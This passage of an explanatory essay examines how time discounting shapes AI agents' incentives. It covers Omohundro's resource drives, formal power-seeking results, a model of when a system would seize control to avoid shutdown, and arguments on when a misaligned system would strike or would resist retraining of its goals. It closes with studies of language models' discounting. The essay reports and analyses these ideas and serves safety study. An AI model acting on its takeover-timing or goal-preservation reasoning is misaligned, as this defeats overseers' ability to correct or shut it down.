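| 100 years | 148 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 million years | about 10^54,000 | 16 billion | 43 |

A patient agent whose resources grow in this way would become more willing to attempt long journeys over time. In year 1,000,000, it would send a probe to Andromeda for any return above 43 times the resources spent, which a whole galaxy should easily provide. But the growth cannot last for ever because, as Bostrom notes, the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry the remaining regions out of reach. The agent's resources would then stop growing, and its growth discounting would end. After that, if it had to live off a shrinking stock, it would value later units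 more than earlier ones.

Bostrom's reasoning has two limits. First, it compares costs and benefits that both lie in the future, so it does not show that an agent would spend resources today to develop the first probe. He allows in another note that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from investing in new technology. The second limit applies only to growth discounting and concerns costs other than resources, such as the risk of death. Growth discounting lowers only the value of extra resources, so the gains from expansion shrink while the risk of death remains as serious as before.

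Suppose that each further step outwards would permanently raise the agent's resources by 10 per cent but carry a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, and that a year with 50 units of resources is neutral. With η = 2, a patient agent whose resources would otherwise stay level would take such steps until it had about 4.5 million units a year. With η = 1, it would keep taking them at any level of resources it could ever reach.

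## What does this imply for artificial agents?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often ask what a goal-directed system would do regardless of its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) argues that almost any such system will prefer to acquire resources sooner. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It needs computers to run on and would benefit from money for books and tutors, so it has reason to get both quickly.

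According to Omohundro, a system that acquires a resource early can use it for longer and can stop others from taking it. Neither advantage depends on pure time preference, so a patient agent would also try to acquire resources early.

### Longer use and rivals

Suppose the chess robot will run for ten years, and an extra computer would let it win 100 more games a year. Getting the computer today would add 1,000 wins, while getting it in a year would add 900. The computer is therefore worth a tenth less to the robot if it comes a year later, even though the robot gives every win the same weight.

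How much the robot loses by waiting depends on how long it will last. If it had 100 years to run, a year's delay would take away only a hundredth of the computer's value, so a longer-lived robot would look more patient. The loss also depends on how long the computer will last. If the computer wears out after five years of use, a robot with ten years to run can get the full benefit whether the computer arrives today or in five years.

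Omohundro applies the same reasoning to efficiency. Finding a better search algorithm takes effort only once, and the algorithm then helps for the rest of the system's life, so the system should look for one early.

Rivals are a hazard, like the crows that may eat the blackbird's raspberries. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone else will claim a mineral deposit, a robot that waits five years has a 59 per cent chance of finding it unclaimed. If the robot securely owned the deposit, it would not have this reason to hurry.

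As with the patient saver, a hurry to get resources need not mean a hurry to use them.

Growth discounting may also affect the robot, even though it values its thousandth win as much as its first. Suppose it plays 1,000 games a year and wins 1,000 − 20,000/c of them with c units of computing power, so it wins 800 with 100 units and 900 with 200. An extra unit adds about 2 wins a year at 100 units but only half a win at 200. The robot's utility is linear in wins but concave in computing power, whose marginal value is proportional to 1/c², as it would be if η were 2. If its computing power is growing, the robot will value later units less than earlier ones.

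If the robot could play more games at once and never ran out of good opponents, doubling its computing power might double its wins. Growth in computing power would then give it no reason to discount. The same is true of a system that wants as many paperclips as possible, a standard example in the literature on AI risk, if each paperclip takes the same amount of material. Such systems might still hurry because of rivals or investment returns.

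### Power and the discount factor

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised arguments of this kind in 2021. In their setting, as described in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), an agent moves forever through a finite set of states and maximises a discounted sum of rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that keeps the infinite sum finite. With one step a year, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a δ of about 5 per cent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) summarises the result as showing that, for most reward functions in a broad class of environments, the best policy avoids states that cut off the agent's options, such as shutdown.

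Tarsney's own argument uses no discount factor. His agent faces a finite series of choices and cares only about the final outcome. One position gives the agent more power than another if the agent can produce every probability distribution over outcomes that it could produce from the other position, and some additional ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful of the two positions. If the additional options extend the old ones in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the more powerful position, and would accept a small risk to reach it.

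The usefulness of power does not depend on any particular attitude to time. Tarsney warns, however, that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, in which case his comparison may not rank the options at all. He thinks the argument predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

Patience becomes important when power costs something now and pays off later. In Saklakov's model, a system earns a reward r at every step. If it leaves people in control, they shut it down with probability p at each step, and it earns nothing afterwards. It can instead take control permanently, which costs it the current step's reward and a further amount C but removes the risk of shutdown. The two policies are worth

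leaving people in control: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

taking control: γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1 per cent, leaving people in control is worth about 50 steps of reward, and taking control is worth 99 steps minus the cost, C. Taking control is therefore better if C is below about 49 steps. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10 per cent, it is better only if C is below 3.7 steps.

If C is zero, the system prefers to take control when γ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). Saklakov calls this threshold the critical patience level. It is 0.91 for a 1 per cent chance of shutdown and 0.99 for a 0.01 per cent chance. How patient a system with a given γ is depends on the length of a step. A system with a γ of 0.99 a year is quite patient, but one with a γ of 0.99 a day gives a reward a year away only 2.6 per cent of its full weight.

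As γ approaches 1, the model implies that a system would accept any finite loss to escape even a tiny risk of shutdown. This result requires an endless future, because a system with 100 steps left could gain at most 100 steps of reward by escaping shutdown. The model also assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds, that the reward per step stays the same afterwards, and that the system's goal gives no weight to harming people. If the goal counts such harm as a very large loss, C is too high for any realistic degree of patience to make taking control worthwhile.

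### Does growth discounting lower γ?

The discount factor, γ, multiplies the whole reward of a later step, while growth discounting lowers only the value of an extra unit of resources. A patient agent whose resources are growing therefore has a γ of 1, however steeply it discounts later payments.

A hazard reduces all the expected reward from later steps. In Saklakov's formula, the chance of surviving each step, 1 − p, multiplies the discount factor γ. But a system may be able to remove a hazard by taking control, which would not remove its own time preference.

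Suppose four systems each run for up to 100 years, taking one step a year, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each year. Apart from that risk, they all value a small unit of resources due next year at about 0.95 of a unit now, but for different reasons. The table applies Saklakov's comparison to this finite period, assuming all years are equally good.

| Reason for valuing next year's unit at 0.95 | Highest cost at which taking control would pay |
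|---|---|
| Growing resources | 36 years of reward |
| Pure time preference | 2.1 years of reward |
| A 5 per cent yearly risk of destruction that control would not prevent | 2.1 years of reward |
| A 5 per cent yearly risk of destruction that control would prevent | 82 years of reward |

The figure for growing resources is probably too low, because later years would be better than the present one. These systems would make the same choices between dated payments, but the most they would pay to escape shutdown differs by a factor of about forty. It would therefore be a serious mistake to infer from steep discounting of payments that a system has little interest in its own survival.

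### Would a misaligned system wait?

A misaligned system is one whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it. In Saklakov's model, it should act against them immediately or never, because waiting increases its risk of being shut down without changing its chance of success or what it would lose by acting. He acknowledges that the analysis would change if the system's prospects improved with time.

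In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that waiting would improve such a system's chances of success. A system that doesn't age could spend decades gaining resources and trust while people came to depend on it. By the time it acted openly, they would be much less able to resist.

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite. Training might change the system's goal before it acts, or its developers might correct or replace it. If the system expects this, it may act before it is strong enough to be confident of success. The first attempt could then come from a weaker system than people usually imagine, and be easier to defeat.

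The post suggests that the system would compare the rate of "goal decay" with the rate at which its chance of success improves. Suppose a patient system has a 10 per cent chance of success now, and this rises by 2 percentage points each year. Losing its goal is as bad for it as failing, and success is worth the same at any date. If h is the yearly rate at which it risks losing its goal or its opportunity, and q(t) is its chance of success in year t, it should choose the date that maximises

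q(t) · e^(−ht)

The agent should wait as long as its chance of success grows proportionally faster than h. If h is 20 per cent or more, it should act immediately. If h is 10 per cent, it should wait five years, until its chance of success reaches 20 per cent. If h is 2 per cent, it should wait 45 years, until success is certain.

So Yampolskiy and the forum post may agree about how such a system would reason. Their conclusions differ because they describe different rates of loss. A system that could protect its goal during training would have much less reason to hurry. The post also considers risks outside training, such as a company ending its project. The author guesses that these are smaller than the risk from training but harder for the system to avoid.

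Pure time preference would add δ to h. A system with a δ of 8 per cent and an h of 2 per cent would wait five years, as would a patient system with a δ of zero and an h of 10 per cent. Early action would therefore not show that a system was impatient.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected to treating takeover as the obvious plan. The reader suggested that a system weaker than the rest of the world combined could trade, negotiate for legal rights or argue for its values in writing that might have influence even after the system was deleted. Another thought that the earliest systems able to attempt a takeover might not reason well about when to act, so some might act early and others wait without good reason. A third thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would have one fixed goal that it wanted to protect from training.

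Growth discounting strengthens the case for peaceful methods if the system is already prospering. Suppose a system has logarithmic utility, regards 50 units a year as neutral, expects its resources to stay at their present level, and can gamble its existence for an extra 900 units a year. With 100 units, it would take the gamble if the chance of success were above 23 per cent. With 1,000 units, the chance would have to be above 82 per cent, because the system would have more to lose and the same prize would add less utility. A system with linear utility would also be more cautious when it had more resources, but its thresholds would be only 5 and 51 per cent.

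### A discount inside the goal

A developer might hope to make a system safer by building a high δ into its goal. In Saklakov's model, very short-sighted systems have little reason to take control, though he notes they may also be bad at long-term tasks. A short-sighted system could still cause harm for an immediate gain.

If the discount were part of the goal, the system would have a reason to keep it. Omohundro argues that systems will usually protect their utility functions, because a system with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. In his example, a chess robot would resist being changed to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

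The same reasoning applies to time preference. The earlier investor, with 10,000 units of wealth and a δ of 5 per cent, spends about 503 units every year. If someone made it patient, it would switch to the plan that starts at 100 units and grows by 5 per cent a year. The new plan would be as bad, by the investor's original standard, as cutting its original spending by 48 per cent in every year, so the investor would resist the change.

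An agent with a pure time preference would resist a change to its goal less strongly if the change took effect much later. If its discount rate, δ, is 5 per cent a year, it gives anything that happens in year 100 less than 1 per cent of its full weight, so it would give up little now to prevent a change that takes effect then.

A hyperbolic discounter that foresees overturning its own plans has a reason to change itself, but it would not choose to become fully patient. It could instead permanently fix the weight it now gives to each calendar date. It would then keep its strong preference for the next few years but weigh neighbouring years a century away almost equally, even when they arrive.

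Rayhawk observed that instrumental discounting lasts only as long as its causes. A developer who mistook it for part of the system's goal would be wrong to expect the same behaviour in new circumstances.

How a system was trained does not settle which kind of discount it has. Developers often use a discount factor when they train a system by reward, but the system may not adopt the discounted sum of rewards as its own goal. Tarsney points out that successfully training a system for a task does not guarantee that it will have a particular final goal.

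### What do language models choose?

Language models can answer the same questions that economists ask people about payments at different dates. In the largest test considered here, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (*EconEvals*, 2026) studied 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user, who could receive $100 immediately or a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For a delay of one year, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120. They asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the trials.

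For each model, Fish and colleagues found the yearly interest rate that best matched its choices. They also calculated a reliability score, which would be 1 if a single rate explained every choice. The rates ranged from 3.8 to 11.4 per cent, with a median of 5.7 per cent. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Overall rate | One month | Six months | One year | Five years | Reliability |
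|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |

All but one of the models had a reliability score of at least 0.80, and newer models tended to be more consistent. The models could also do the necessary arithmetic. When Fish and colleagues stated the interest rate that the user wanted, the 15 models they tested chose correctly in at least 94 per cent of cases.

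These rates are far below the 35 per cent that older studies typically found in people, but they don't show that language models are more patient than people, because the models were choosing for someone else. If the user has a bank account, the right choice depends on the interest rate and not on anyone's time preference. American savers could earn around 4 per cent for much of the time that Fish and colleagues were collecting data, so the models with the lowest rates were giving roughly the advice a competent financial adviser would give.

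Nine of the 16 models had their highest rate at a delay of one month. This could indicate hyperbolic discounting, which another research group had suggested as an explanation for models' choices. Fish and colleagues suggest that a fixed cost of waiting could also explain it. Such a cost greatly raises the apparent yearly rate for a short delay but barely changes it over five years. For example, if a model applied a yearly rate of 10 per cent and also subtracted $1.23 for the inconvenience of any delay, its apparent rates at the four delays would be about 25, 12, 11 and 10 per cent, close to the pattern for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

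The same model once chose $100 immediately over $105 in a month. Its written explanation mentioned that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money, and that $5 might not be worth the trouble of waiting. It also mentioned the lack of information about the user's financial cushion. Most of these are instrumental reasons. A written explanation may not reveal what produced the choice, but this one suggests that the question left out information a careful adviser would want.

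Fish and colleagues also tried 36 different names for the user with six of the models. The choice of model accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant overall effect. The researchers did not vary the user's income or expected wealth.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, asked 12 models which option they themselves would prefer in choices between tiny sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model saw a list of choices and had to give the number of the question at which it would first switch to the later payment. Across trials, some instructions told it to act as an AI, a man, a woman, a finance minister or someone living in a particular country, and others told it to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

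The design could produce discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. Someone just willing to wait four weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 would have a factor of 0.95 for that delay, which compounds to about 0.51 over a year. The choices were too coarse to detect yearly discount rates as low as those in *EconEvals*.

Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, changed their choices strongly in the intended direction when told to focus on the future or the present. Some others, including GPT-4o, changed theirs in the opposite direction. Grok-3 and Google's gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model were widely scattered. Mazyaki and colleagues compare the scattered answers to the output of a random number generator. Treating a discount rate fitted to such answers as a preference would be a mistake.

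The two models that followed the instructions also chose later payments when told to act as an AI. Mazyaki and colleagues take this to mean that the models see themselves as future-oriented. It could equally reflect what the models had learned about how people expect an AI to behave. Since a single sentence could make the same models look patient or impatient, their answers are weak evidence for a fixed time preference.

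One of their instructions, to imagine a national disaster with scarce resources and an uncertain future, comes closer to growth discounting. Given this instruction, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini favoured earlier payments. A patient person would do the same if they were poor now and expected to recover, but the instruction did not specify whether things would improve. Uncertainty could also make someone doubt the later payment, or save for an even worse year. We cannot tell which of these considerations affected the models' choices.

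### How could one test for growth discounting?

Neither study varied expected wealth on its own, which a test for growth discounting would require. A researcher could tell a model that a user cannot save or borrow and must spend any payment when it arrives. The user's spending could stay level, double or halve over the next year. For a patient user with an η of 1.5, these are the small payments next year that would be worth as much as $100 now:

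| User's spending next year | No saving or borrowing | Saving and borrowing at 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Half this year's | $35 | $104 |
| The same | $100 | $104 |
| Twice this year's | $283 | $104 |

The range of payments would have to be much wider than in *EconEvals*, where the largest amount for a one-year delay was $120. If a model's answers followed the table, this would show that it can account for growth discounting when advising someone. If it gave the same sum in every case, it would be ignoring the user's circumstances, either by applying a fixed rate or by assuming that the user had a bank account despite the instructions.

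Researchers would still learn nothing from such a test about the model's own resources, because a language model that answers one question and stops has no stream of resources to which the formula for D(t) could apply. A better test of growth discounting in an artificial agent would give it a task lasting many periods, with a budget that it had to use as it arrived and a score that rose less with each extra unit used in a period. The researcher could then offer it extra units at different dates, with budgets that grew, stayed level or shrank. A patient agent that understood the task would want the extra units early if its budget was growing and late if it was shrinking, and would have no preference between dates if it was level.
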